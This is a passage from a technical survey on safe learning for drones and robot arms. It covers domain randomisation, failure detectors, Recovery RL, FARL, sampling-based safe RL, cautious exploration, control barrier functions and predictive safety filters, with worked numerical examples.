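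Randomisation also makes drones slower. A drone with a maximum sideways acceleration of a can fly a turn of radius r at a speed of at most √(ar). If its motors might be 30 percent weaker than expected and it cannot detect this, the safe speed is √0.7 times the usual one, or 16 percent lower. If they might be 50 percent weaker, it is 29 percent lower. MonoRace's fastest policy did train with narrower variations in some properties than its most reliable one, although the two also differed in other ways.

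Swift's fitted error models suited one track very closely, whereas MonoRace used randomisation. Randomisation alone had failed in simulated tests by Swift's developers, but MonoRace's later success suggests that this failure was specific to the version they tested rather than a limit of the method.

### Which changes trial and error withstands

A racing policy trained by trial and error can still memorize a route. Robot arms provide a clearer test of what this training adds to imitation. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, trained the same vision-language-action model both ways to put an object on a plate in simulation. One version imitated 16,000 demonstrations, and adding more did not improve it further. The other learned by trial and error using PPO, with rewards of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it. Both trained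 with 16 objects, 16 table surfaces and varied positions.

The researchers then changed one thing at a time. The last two columns show how much of its original success rate each version kept:

| Condition | Imitation | Trial and error | Kept by imitation | Kept by trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| New table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Heavy image noise | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
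| New wording of the instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% | 95% |
| New objects | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| New object and plate positions | 56.8% | 80.7% | 73% | 86% |
| New starting pose of the robot | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

Trial and error helped most when the robot or the object was in an unexpected place. The practising robot often missed, so it gained experience of trying again, and its training movements covered a wider area and more gripper angles. When the object moved, the imitating robot tended to carry on as if it hadn't. Practice added little protection against visual changes such as an unfamiliar table, because a robot learns nothing about those from missing a grasp.

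The gap may be smaller with better demonstrations. A motion planner produced the ones in this study, so they lacked the recoveries that HIL-SERL gets from human corrections. The study also covers only one kind of task, and only in simulation.

Trial-and-error learning seems to need varied practice to generalize, as it did on the racetracks. Liu's team varied objects, tables and positions during training. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (September 2026), a different model was trained with PPO after imitation, but only on its original scenes and instructions. PPO changed its success rate on two sets of altered tasks by no more than 4 percentage points.

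### Adapting in flight

A drone can also respond to conditions as it meets them. Swift did this in a limited way, using a Kalman filter to keep re-estimating the tracking camera's drift. A more dramatic example is MonoRace, whose accelerometer could measure up to 16 g. Hard turns combined with vibration exceeded that limit, and the false readings ruined the position estimate, so several flights ended in crashes.

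The team added a check that compares the measured acceleration with the one that a mathematical model of the drone predicts from its motors and motion:

‖a_model − a_measured‖ > 22 m/s²

When the measurement differs from the prediction by more than this threshold, the software uses the prediction instead and gives more weight to the camera. The policy doesn't change. With the winning policy, two of four flights succeeded without the check, and all three succeeded with it. These are too few flights to prove much, but the new software also correctly reconstructed the path into the gate when the team ran it on recordings of the failed flights.

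The rule treats any large disagreement between the measurement and the model as the sensor's error, which works because the team had already identified the fault. If a propeller broke, the measurement might be right and the model wrong, and the software would then discard the correct measurement.

A policy with memory might learn to adapt more generally by inferring from the last few moments how the drone is responding. Green and colleagues found that a network with memory scored 13 percent lower than one without. But their tests varied the track, and the policy's inputs already described the next gates. Memory might be more useful when something hidden changes, such as the strength of a motor.

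### Detectors that warn of failure

If a policy can't handle a situation, a separate program may be able to detect that it is failing. One approach raises an alarm whenever the robot's situation differs from its training data. That suits a robot with a single job, but a general-purpose model is often given new tasks and succeeds at some of them, so this approach can raise false alarms. *SAFE* (2025) therefore trains a detector on both successful and failed attempts.

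The detector reads the internal activity of a vision-language-action model, the numbers in its last layer just before it produces a movement. A small network g converts these numbers, e, into a value, and σ squeezes that value to between 0 and 1. The failure score s is the running total:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Training raises this score for failed attempts and lowers it for successful ones. People only have to label each attempt as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong.

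The alarm sounds when the robot's score s_t exceeds μ_t + h_t, where μ_t is the average score of successful attempts at that moment and h_t is a safety margin. Suppose successful attempts gain 0.1 per step on average and the margin is 0.9. After ten normal steps, a robot has a score of 1.0 and the threshold is 1.9. It then drops a pot, and each step after that adds 0.7 to its score. One step later, the score is 1.7 and the threshold is 2.0. After another step, the score is 2.4 and the threshold is 2.1, so the alarm sounds.

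Engineers set the margin with a method called conformal prediction. In simplified form, they take 99 successful attempts that the detector did not train on and record the most that each attempt's score rose above the average. They sort these 99 numbers and use the 90th smallest as the margin. A new successful attempt is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at most a 10 percent chance of exceeding the margin and causing a false alarm.

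The guarantee holds only if the new attempt comes from the same conditions as the 99. It also doesn't limit missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

In tests on a real arm with 13 tasks, the detector was trained on ten and then tested on the other three as well. Performance was measured as the percentage chance that the detector scores a failed attempt higher than a successful one, so guessing would give 50. The detector reached 86.8 on familiar tasks but only 64.2 on unfamiliar ones, where a robot would need it most. False alarms on unfamiliar tasks also exceeded the promised rate in three of five sets of experiments.

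It also tended to miss failed attempts that looked normal until time ran out. Other alarms came only after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper, early enough to call for help but too late to stop a glass from falling.

When failures are rare, most of a failure detector's alarms can be false, just as most of a reward model's rewards can be wrong when successes are rare. Suppose a robot succeeds in 900 of 1,000 attempts, and its detector has a false-alarm rate of 15 percent and catches 80 percent of failures. It raises 135 false alarms and 80 correct ones. A higher alarm threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more failures, and *SAFE* points out that a missed failure can be far worse than a false alarm where safety is at stake.

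Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to keep the thresholds reliable when conditions change. They added attempts with distracting objects, clutter and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its margin. They then tested it on a real arm under stronger changes, using a score that combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of failures caught. The added variety helped, as it did for the policies, raising the score from 0.75 to 0.81 with one robot model and from 0.41 to 0.54 with another. Predicting failure every time would have scored 0.77 and 0.73, so with the second model the detector was still less useful than a constant alarm. The detectors' scores are averages over nine threshold settings, some of them poor choices, so a well-chosen setting would do better.

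### What a drone can do after an alarm

A robot arm can usually stop, move back or wait for a person when its detector raises an alarm. Stopping can cause harm if the arm is holding something hot or pressing on a jammed part, but it gives people time to decide what to do. A racing drone, by contrast, has to keep controlling its motors while it slows down.

Swift's drone could produce thrust of about 4.1 times its weight. To hold its height while braking, it must spend one of those 4.1 on gravity, which leaves √(4.1² − 1²), or about 4 times its weight, to slow it down. That is a deceleration of 39 metres per second squared. From its top speed of about 22 metres per second, the stopping distance is

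v² / 2a = 22² / (2 × 39) = 6.2 metres

The system's delay of 40 milliseconds adds almost another metre to the stopping distance, and tilting the drone to brake adds more, though air resistance shortens it a little. The gates on Swift's track were about 11 metres apart along the course. An alarm in the second half of that distance would often come too late for the drone to stop before the next gate.

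Cutting the motors is worse, because a drone flying level at that speed, 3 metres above the floor, would travel about 17 metres before it hit the floor. Hovering or landing under control requires a good estimate of position, and a bad estimate may be what caused the alarm. Climbing, the override that Amodei and colleagues described for a helicopter, helps outdoors but not under a ceiling. MonoRace responded to a false accelerometer reading by continuing to fly using predictions, because it had no safer alternative at that moment.

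The warning therefore has to come while the drone still has room to react. Flying more slowly gives it more room, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, about 1.6 metres in this example. The drone could also switch to a slower, more cautious policy after an alarm, if that policy had been trained to take over at high speed. Green and colleagues call for provably safe fallback controllers. A safety filter applies a similar idea to every command, without waiting for an alarm.

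## Predicting danger and recovering from it during practice: failure-aware learning

An alarm and a cautious fallback can also protect a robot while it is still learning, when its actions are least reliable. Fixed limits like HIL-SERL's caps on force and position only work for dangers that engineers can describe in advance. When a robot pushes a glass past a wall, the same movement may be harmless in one place and break the glass in another. The robot has to learn which actions lead to harm, preferably from only a few failures.

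### Why a penalty for damage is not enough

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever damage occurs:

R′ = R − λC

where C is 1 if something broke and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose the robot earns 1 for delivering the glass, and can push it fast, push it slowly or stay still. Its average reward depends on λ:

| Choice | Delivers glass | Breaks glass | λ = 5 | λ = 20 | λ = 100 |
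|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push fast | 90% | 5% | 0.65 | −0.10 | −4.10 |
| Push slowly | 60% | 1% | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Stay still | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty must be large enough to make the robot careful but small enough that it still attempts the task. A penalty that suits a skilled robot can also stop a beginner from trying. If a beginner delivers the glass 10 percent of the time and breaks it 5 percent of the time even when pushing slowly, a λ of 20 gives it an average score of −0.90, so it learns to stay still. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) tuned a penalty of this kind for six simulated tasks, and the best values ranged from 20 to 3,000.

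The penalty also comes too late. A robot that has never hit a wall has never been penalized for it, so it has no reason to slow down near one. *SafeDojo* (2026) likewise objects that penalty-based methods can't anticipate violations.

### A limit on expected damage

Instead of putting a price on damage, a designer can decide how much to tolerate. The constrained objective is

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

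where C is now the total cost of an episode, such as the number of damaging events, and d is the limit. A common way to solve this, called Lagrangian relaxation, keeps the penalty but adjusts λ automatically. The penalty rises while the expected cost is above d and falls while it is below. This saves the designer from guessing λ, but the system still needs accidents, or a good prediction of them, to estimate the cost. According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), such methods often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious.

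The limit applies to an average, so if d is 0.01 damaging events per attempt, the robot can cause 100 of them in 10,000 attempts and still satisfy the constraint. At that rate, it has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 attempts without damage. The damage can also be concentrated, since a robot that causes damage every time from one starting position in 100, and never from the others, meets the same limit.

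A stricter limit takes more attempts to check. If d is 0.0001, engineers need about 30,000 attempts without damage to confirm it, by the same calculation as for RL-100's perfect scores.

Many algorithms also meet the limit only once training has finished. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) applies it to every policy during training, but a fixed limit still lets the total number of damaging events grow with practice. The paper proves that the total grows much more slowly if the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t measures the practice so far. For example, a limit of 0.1/√t on attempt t allows about 20 damaging events in 10,000 attempts and 40 in 40,000.

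### Recovery RL: one policy for the task, another for safety

Thananjeyan and colleagues trained separate policies for performing the task and avoiding danger. The task policy learns only to earn reward, and a recovery policy, which learns only to reduce danger, takes over when the estimated risk gets too high.

The estimate, Q_risk, is the probability of a future accident, with later accidents counting for less:

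Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the robot is already in a harmful state and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. This is the Bellman equation with harm in place of reward. The factor (1 − c) is there because an accident ends the episode.

In one simulated task, the robot has to lift a red block out of a group without toppling any blocks. One version of the system used a γ_risk of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35. Suppose the risk estimate for a sideways push is 0.20, but the push leads to a situation where the average estimate is 0.60. The target is 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.51, and training raises the estimate for the push towards it. Once that estimate passes 0.35, the recovery policy replaces the push with its own action.

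The discount determines how early the warning comes. If toppling is certain in six steps, the correct value is 0.85⁶, or 0.38, and the recovery policy takes over. With seven steps to go, the value is 0.32 and the task policy keeps control. If an accident has a 50 percent chance, the switch happens only two steps ahead. A higher γ_risk gives an earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too high a value spreads the risk so widely that safe and unsafe states are hard to tell apart.

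When the recovery policy takes over, the system records the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. If the task policy proposes a dangerous push and the recovery policy backs the arm away, the task policy learns that proposing the push doesn't bring the arm closer to the block. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely succeeded.

The risk estimate and the recovery policy are first trained on accidents that people caused deliberately. For the block task, the researchers guided the gripper towards the red block and added random errors to its movements once it was close. Of the 20,000 recorded steps, 363 were violations. The method still worked well with only 1,000 recorded steps, but it did much worse without this initial training.

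In simulation, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a real surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, it achieved three times as many, over three training runs. These ratios exclude the accidents staged beforehand to provide training data, although the rival methods that used a risk estimate received the same data.

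The remaining accidents had different causes. In the block task, at least 95 percent happened while the recovery policy was already in control, so the system had detected the danger but could not escape it, perhaps because it detected it too late. On the surgical robot, none happened while the recovery policy was in control, so the risk estimate had missed every one. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a person when the robot can detect danger but not escape it, though this wouldn't help when the robot fails to detect the danger.

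### Failure-Aware RL: practice on a real arm

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, applied the two-policy design to a robot that has learned a task from demonstrations and needs practice to improve. They target failures that need a person to step in, such as a broken glass, spilled water, an object knocked out of reach or a damaged arm. They don't count a push that falls short, because the robot can try again.

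Before practice, their system, FARL, learns from three kinds of recording. On the real arm, an operator needed 10 to 20 minutes for each kind:

- **Task demonstrations** show how to do the task, and train the task policy.
- **Recovery demonstrations** begin when the robot is close to a failure. Li and colleagues had the operator spot the approaching failure and correct it, and the recovery policy learned from these corrections.
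- **Failure demonstrations** show the operator steering the robot into failures it would probably encounter on its own.

The task and failure demonstrations also train a world model. This network compresses the robot's observation into a list of numbers, predicts how an action will change them, and estimates whether the action will cause a failure. Before each movement, the system uses the model to play out the task policy's next few steps and adds up the predicted failures:

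C_H = c₀ + γ_risk c₁ + γ_risk² c₂ + … + γ_risk^H c_H

where c₀ is the predicted failure cost of the proposed action and the other terms belong to the steps after it. If C_H is at or below a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses another.

Suppose the model predicts a failure cost of 0.02 for the proposed push, then 0.10 and 0.40 for the next two steps as the glass nears the wall. With a γ_risk of 0.9, the total is 0.02 + 0.09 + 0.324, or about 0.43. If the threshold is 0.3, the robot rejects the push, even though the push itself is almost harmless.

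During practice, PPO improves only the task policy. The recovery policy and world model stay fixed, because there are too few failures to retrain them on. Unlike Recovery RL, FARL stores the recovery action itself when the recovery policy takes over, so the task policy can learn to imitate a good correction.

In simulation, Li and colleagues counted the episodes with a failure during a million steps of practice. FARL had 43.6 percent fewer than the same training without protection. They also replaced either the world model, with a risk estimate like Recovery RL's, or the recovery policy, with a planner that searched the world model for a safe action:

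| Simulated task | FARL | Recovery RL's risk estimate | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push puck, stay in bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kick ball, stay in bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push fragile object behind wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push object past vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Looking ahead helped most with the rolling ball, which keeps moving after the robot lets it go. The differences on the vase task were small compared with the variation between runs. Even with protection, the robot failed hundreds or thousands of times, which would be too expensive with real vases.

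Three standard algorithms for the constrained objective did far worse than FARL when they started from the same pretrained policy. On the puck task, FARL's average return was 4,594, and the best of the three reached 421. Li and colleagues suspect that these algorithms pull the policy away from what it learned from demonstrations.

The real arm practised three tasks for 50 episodes each. It pushed an object behind a wall, pushed an object while a person moved a decorative flower in its way, and kicked a ball across uneven turf. Failures during practice fell by an average of 73.1 percent compared with unprotected training. (The count is of failing steps, so an accident that lasted several steps may have counted more than once.)

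Li and colleagues did not count failures after training. They measured only the average return, before and after practice:

| Real task | Unprotected, before | Unprotected, after | FARL, before | FARL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push behind wall | 343 | 369 | 350 | 364 |
| Push past flower | 263 | 308 | 321 | 385 |
| Kick ball | 513 | 616 | 579 | 639 |

Li and colleagues report that FARL improved on its own starting scores by an average of 11.3 percent. By the same calculation, unprotected training gained 15.0 percent. FARL finished ahead on two tasks, but it had also started ahead, even though both methods began with the same pretrained policy. Returns varied so much between episodes that they don't show whether protection helped or hurt learning.

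They also leave open whether the finished task policy is safe by itself. A robot that relied on the recovery policy to avoid the wall might hit it if someone switched that policy off. A fairer count of the damage would also include the staged failures, since the operator may have caused many of them before practice began. Those failures did little harm here because the object was only assumed to be fragile. If the task involved a real glass, the operator could stage the failures with a plastic one, provided it slid the same way.

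### Planning for several possible versions of the physics

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from what the robot doesn't know about its own dynamics. A car that has never taken a corner at speed can't be sure whether its tyres will grip. Their method, SBSRL, keeps M different models of how the car might respond, all consistent with what it knows so far. It then looks for the policy with the most reward that meets the cost limit in every model:

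J(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for m = 1, …, M

Here J(π, f_m) is the expected cost of policy π if model f_m is correct, and Δ is a safety margin. Suppose the limit, after subtracting the margin, is 15, and five models predict costs of 4, 6, 7, 9 and 19. The average is 9, so a planner that used only the average would accept the policy. SBSRL rejects it because the fifth model's prediction is above 15. As the car gathers data, the models become more similar and faster policies become acceptable.

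The method makes the robot gather that data by requiring each new policy to visit situations where the models are uncertain enough. This requirement has no effect if the most rewarding safe policy already meets it. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet it.

The guarantee of safety rests on three assumptions:

- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
- Engineers have a prior model of the robot and know a limit on how wrong it can be.
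- At least one policy is safe, with room to spare, under every version of the physics that this prior model allows.

With high probability, every policy the robot then tries has an expected cost within the limit. Under two further assumptions, about smoothness and how quickly data reduces uncertainty, exploration ends after a finite number of episodes with a policy nearly as good as the best one the robot can reach safely. But the guarantee still concerns expected cost, so a limit of 0.01 damaging events per attempt would permit the same 100 events in 10,000 attempts.

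The proof also requires enough models for at least one to be close to the truth. The simulated tests used 30 models, but if a randomly drawn model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being close, it takes about 3,000 to be 95 percent confident that at least one is.

In those tests, which involved swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within its limits throughout training. A version that used only the average model broke them on both tasks. The main tests sampled the physics with a faster method that the proof doesn't cover, but a version that followed the proof more closely did equally well.

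Vignola and colleagues also tested a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a stack of tyres. They first recorded 25,000 steps with a slow, safe policy, about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps a second. The car then practised for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It improved on the starting policy and kept the energy lost in collisions within a limit that allowed light contact with the tyres. This version used five neural networks as its models, and the researchers state that the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to it.

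### A danger predictor needs examples of danger

FARL learned about collisions from collisions, and this reliance on failures is the central objection to learned protection. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) ask how a robot can learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two actions is extremely good and the other is extremely bad, and the robot can only guess which is which because nothing distinguishes them in advance. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves a related result. If safe actions reveal nothing about whether the others are safe, a learner that must avoid every violation can never move beyond the actions it started with.

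A robot can learn from its accidents if the damage is repairable. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) analyses a rule that permanently drops an action the first time it causes damage. The robot eventually finds every unsafe action, with one accident for each. Rarer dangers take longer to find, and an action that causes damage once in 10,000 uses takes an average of 10,000 uses to detect. The rule is also no use if the first accident could injure someone.

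**Simulated failures.** SafeDojo trains robot policies entirely inside a learned video model, so practice causes no real collisions. But the model can show a collision accurately only if its own training data includes examples of collisions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes another approach, in which a generative model alters successful demonstrations to produce failures paired with corrections, and a filter removes physically implausible ones.

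In *Recova* (2026), an AI agent explores failures in a digital copy of the scene and develops ways to recover from them, then tests and refines those recoveries on real robots. Further training on real attempts and human demonstrations raised average success from 23.8 to 77.5 percent, and the recovery skills raised it to 87.5 percent. Simulation evidently supplied useful examples, but people still had to step in when no recovery worked.

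Recovery RL's results suggest that a few hundred recorded violations can be enough to train a danger predictor for one task, but collecting them takes effort. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes an earlier failure classifier that needed about 2,000 recordings, or roughly two hours of robot time. Training on past accidents also does little to prepare a predictor for new kinds, so one trained on toppled blocks can't be expected to recognize a leaking bottle.

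A person knows that a glass will break if it falls, and can label a situation as dangerous without letting the accident happen. ShieldVLA instead uses a vision-language model to score danger from images according to written criteria. It reduced the total safety cost by an average of 57 percent across five benchmarks, with higher task success than an earlier method, SafeVLA. But like an automatic judge of success, the model can miss what the camera doesn't show, such as a loose grip on a glass.

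The robot can also ask a person what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general a learner must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, because small risks compound. A 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round leaves only a 37 percent chance over 1,000 rounds. But if the helper's behaviour follows a pattern that the robot could learn in an ordinary, harmless setting, the robot can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the helper's.

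**Caution under uncertainty.** A robot can avoid unfamiliar situations without knowing what is dangerous about them. Liaw and Plaut study a robot that can either follow its existing policy or do nothing, which always gives a reward of 0. They assume that similar situations give similar rewards. Suppose the policy's reward is 0.5 in a familiar situation and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance from it. At a distance of 0.2, the worst possible reward is 0.1, so the robot can safely act. At a distance of 1, the reward could be −1.5, so a cautious robot does nothing.

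Liaw and Plaut prove that this kind of caution can be essential, because a learner that always acts on its first round can have an infinite expected loss. They also prove that if every situation is far from familiar, the robot can't safely find out where it could act, so it has to do nothing forever. The approach also requires doing nothing to be safe, which it isn't for a drone in flight.

Measuring unfamiliarity is difficult too. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) tested a detector based on a policy's uncertainty on nine simulated tasks, where the policy succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time. The detector had the best result of the methods compared, but it classified only 79.4 percent of attempts correctly. Its alarms came on average almost halfway through the time allowed. Caution also can't help with a danger that looks familiar, such as a glass with a crack the camera can't see.

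Of these approaches, staged and simulated failures have the best evidence from real robot arms, but they cover only dangers that someone thought to include or that the simulator happens to produce. Caution can cover other dangers, but it works best for robots that can stop safely and ask for help.

### Can caution keep a robot from the solution?

A robot that avoids everything risky may never learn to do its task. Suppose getting a peg into its socket requires pressing briefly on the rim, and the predictor gives this action a risk of 0.10. With a threshold of 0.05, the recovery policy pulls the arm back every time, and the robot never receives a reward. A threshold of 0.15 allows the insertion, but also every other action with a risk up to 0.15, including some that could crack the socket.

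Li and colleagues' theoretical argument for FARL avoids this problem by assuming that safe actions lead to better results on average than risky ones. Under that assumption, they show that replacing risky actions speeds up learning. The assumption is plausible when the risk is hitting a wall, because a collision ruins the attempt anyway, but less plausible in assembly, where useful and damaging actions may differ only slightly in force.

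SBSRL has a different restriction. It can find the best policy only among those it can reach through a series of small, safe changes. If the race car starts with a policy that passes to the left of the tyres, and every policy in between hits them, it may never discover a faster route on the right.

In the experiments, caution rarely hurt performance much and sometimes led to a better way of doing the task. Recovery RL's robot learned to nudge the red block away from the others before gripping it. In simulation, Recovery RL succeeded about as often as the best competing method, or more often, on every task except one with a moving obstacle. But these tasks all had a reasonably safe solution, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where the only solution is risky.

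Caution slows learning less when the learner knows the risks more accurately. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared learners with different initial beliefs about the chance of slipping into a dangerous state. A learner that correctly put the chance at 1 percent would take routes close to danger that a more pessimistic one would have avoided. When it also had a strict limit on risk, the accurate learner almost never entered an unsafe state and approached the best policy faster than any of the others.

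A robot can also begin cautiously and widen its range as it learns. In an example from *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), a learner did this over 20 episodes and 196 steps, with four failures. It learned the part of the safe region that its controller needed, but not the whole region. Where the physics is well known, as it is for a small drone, engineers can calculate which states are dangerous, so the robot doesn't have to learn about them through failure.

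## Restricting a quadcopter to provably safe commands

A limit calculated from a drone's physics doesn't depend on the network, so it holds whatever the policy has learned. A safety filter can check every command and replace the unsafe ones. Alternatively, engineers can let the policy choose only among controllers they have already proved safe.

### The safe set

Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at 5 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s². It needs v²/2a = 25/20 = 1.25 metres to stop. If 40 milliseconds pass between the command to brake and the moment it begins to slow, it travels another 0.2 metres, so it must receive the command at least 1.45 metres from the wall. If it is 1 metre away at the same speed, a collision is already unavoidable, whatever command it receives.

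Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on safety filters, therefore distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment, such as any position in front of the wall. The safe set is smaller, and contains only states from which the system can go on obeying the rules for ever. Leaving out the delay, the drone is in the safe set when

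h = d − v²/2a ≥ 0

where d is its distance from the wall and v is its speed towards it.

A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it. Full braking is enough to keep the drone inside this set, because its stopping distance then shrinks exactly as fast as its distance from the wall, and h never falls. Forward invariance also depends on the controller and the machine, so a drone with weaker brakes would leave the same set.

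For example, a weak battery might cut the braking to 7 m/s². The drone then needs 1.79 metres to stop, or 1.99 metres with the delay. A filter that still uses the old figure commands braking only when the wall is 1.45 metres away, and the drone hits it at about 2.7 m/s. The proof behind the filter is still correct, but it assumes the drone can brake at the old rate.

### Control barrier functions

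A filter could let the drone fly freely until the last moment and then brake fully, but the flight would be jerky. A control barrier function brings the brakes in gradually. Ames and Xu (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, describe filters that limit how quickly h may fall. In its simplest form, the rule is

dh/dt + κh ≥ 0

where κ is a positive constant. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all, so the drone can't cross.

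If u is the drone's acceleration towards the wall, then dh/dt = −v − vu/a, and the rule becomes a limit on u:

u ≤ a(κh/v − 1)

With κ at 2 per second and the drone still flying at 5 m/s, the limit changes with distance as follows:

| Distance from wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25 m | 5.00 m | 10 m/s² |
| 3.75 m | 2.50 m | 0 |
| 2.50 m | 1.25 m | −5 m/s² |
| 1.25 m | 0 | −10 m/s² |

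Many times a second, the filter calculates h from the drone's position and speed, works out the limit, and passes on the policy's command if it obeys the limit. Otherwise it sends the closest command that does. For example, if the policy commands an acceleration of 3 m/s² when the wall is 2.5 metres away, the filter brakes at 5 m/s² instead. For a machine with several motors, finding the closest allowed command is a quadratic program, a type of optimization that computers can solve quickly. A larger κ lets the drone get closer to the wall before the filter acts, but makes the filter intervene more abruptly.

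Finding a suitable h is the hard part. If h were the distance to the wall, dh/dt would be −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Limits can also conflict. A wall ahead might require the drone to brake fully while another drone close behind requires it not to slow down. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the quadratic program may then have no solution. For linear systems, they provide tests that identify regions where a solution always exists.

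### Predictive safety filters

For a complicated machine, nobody may be able to write down a formula for the safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid the formula by having the filter keep a backup plan available at all times:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The filter looks for a plan of N commands that obeys every limit and ends in a small region already known to be safe, such as a slow hover far from any wall. The first command in the plan must be as close as possible to the policy's.
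3. If the filter finds a plan, the drone carries out the first command, and the filter keeps the rest.
4. If it finds none, the drone follows what is left of the last plan.
5. If that plan runs out, the drone has reached the safe region, and a simple controller keeps it there.

Suppose the drone is 2 metres from the wall and flying towards it at 5 m/s, the filter acts ten times a second, and there is no delay. The policy's command is to hold that speed. After a tenth of a second the drone would be 1.5 metres from the wall and could still stop within 1.25 metres, so the filter allows the command. If the policy outputs the same command again, the drone would end up 1 metre from the wall, too close to stop in time. The gentlest braking over the next tenth of a second that leaves enough room to stop is about 4.8 m/s², so the filter sends that command instead.

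A real drone will not follow its plan exactly, so the filter tightens the limits for later steps, where errors have had longer to build up. It also rejects plans that pass through states where its model of the drone is too uncertain. With the settings Wabersich and Zeilinger chose for their test, the region in which a 20-step plan must end shrinks by 38 percent.

In the test, a learning algorithm had to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging down to standing upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185. The filter began with data only from around the hanging position and updated its model after each episode. After eight episodes, or about 30 seconds of practice, the pendulum stood upright and had broken no limits, whereas the same algorithm broke them without the filter. The filter intervened less often as its model improved.

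The theorem guarantees, with a probability the engineer chooses, that the system will obey all its limits at all times. It assumes that a plan exists at the start, that the final region is safe, that some controller could pull the system back towards its plan after a disturbance, and that the model's uncertainty estimate is right. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second calculation that always has a solution. It allows a temporary breach of the limits and steers the system back to where the ordinary filter works. This can return a drone to its assigned airspace after it drifts out, but it cannot undo a crash.

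### Choosing among certified controllers

In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (April 2026), Tsai, Zahed and colleagues aimed to make the filter unnecessary. Their policy picks a conventional controller from a fixed list instead of commanding the motors directly, and that controller keeps the drone close to a planned path. If every controller on the list keeps the drone inside the same safe set, any sequence of choices does too, including the random choices a policy makes while exploring.

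The controllers differ in their gains, which set how strongly they respond to errors. The drone's error, z, consists of 14 numbers that describe how far its position and motion are from the plan. To prove a controller safe, the researchers combine these into a single measure:

V(z) = zᵀPz

where P is a fixed table of weights. If the controller always reduces V when it reaches some level ρ, the drone can never get past that level, and the states with V ≤ ρ form a forward-invariant set. Mathematicians call V a Lyapunov function.

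The April proof has a gap, because it gives each controller its own V. Suppose there are two errors, p and q. Controller A always reduces its V, p² + 4q², and controller B always reduces its V, 4p² + q². Starting from p = 0 and q = 1, A can take the drone to p = 1.9 and q = 0, which lowers A's V from 4 to 3.61. B's V is then 14.44, which B can lower to 13.69 by taking the drone to p = 0 and q = 3.7. Each controller has reduced its own V, but the error has almost quadrupled, and further switching could make it grow without limit.

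In September, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, closed the gap by requiring one P for the whole list:

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≤ −Q for every controller i

Here Aᵢ describes how the errors change under controller i, and Q is positive, so V shrinks at a guaranteed rate unless the planned path changes too abruptly. Every controller reduces the same V, so the policy can switch between controllers at any moment.

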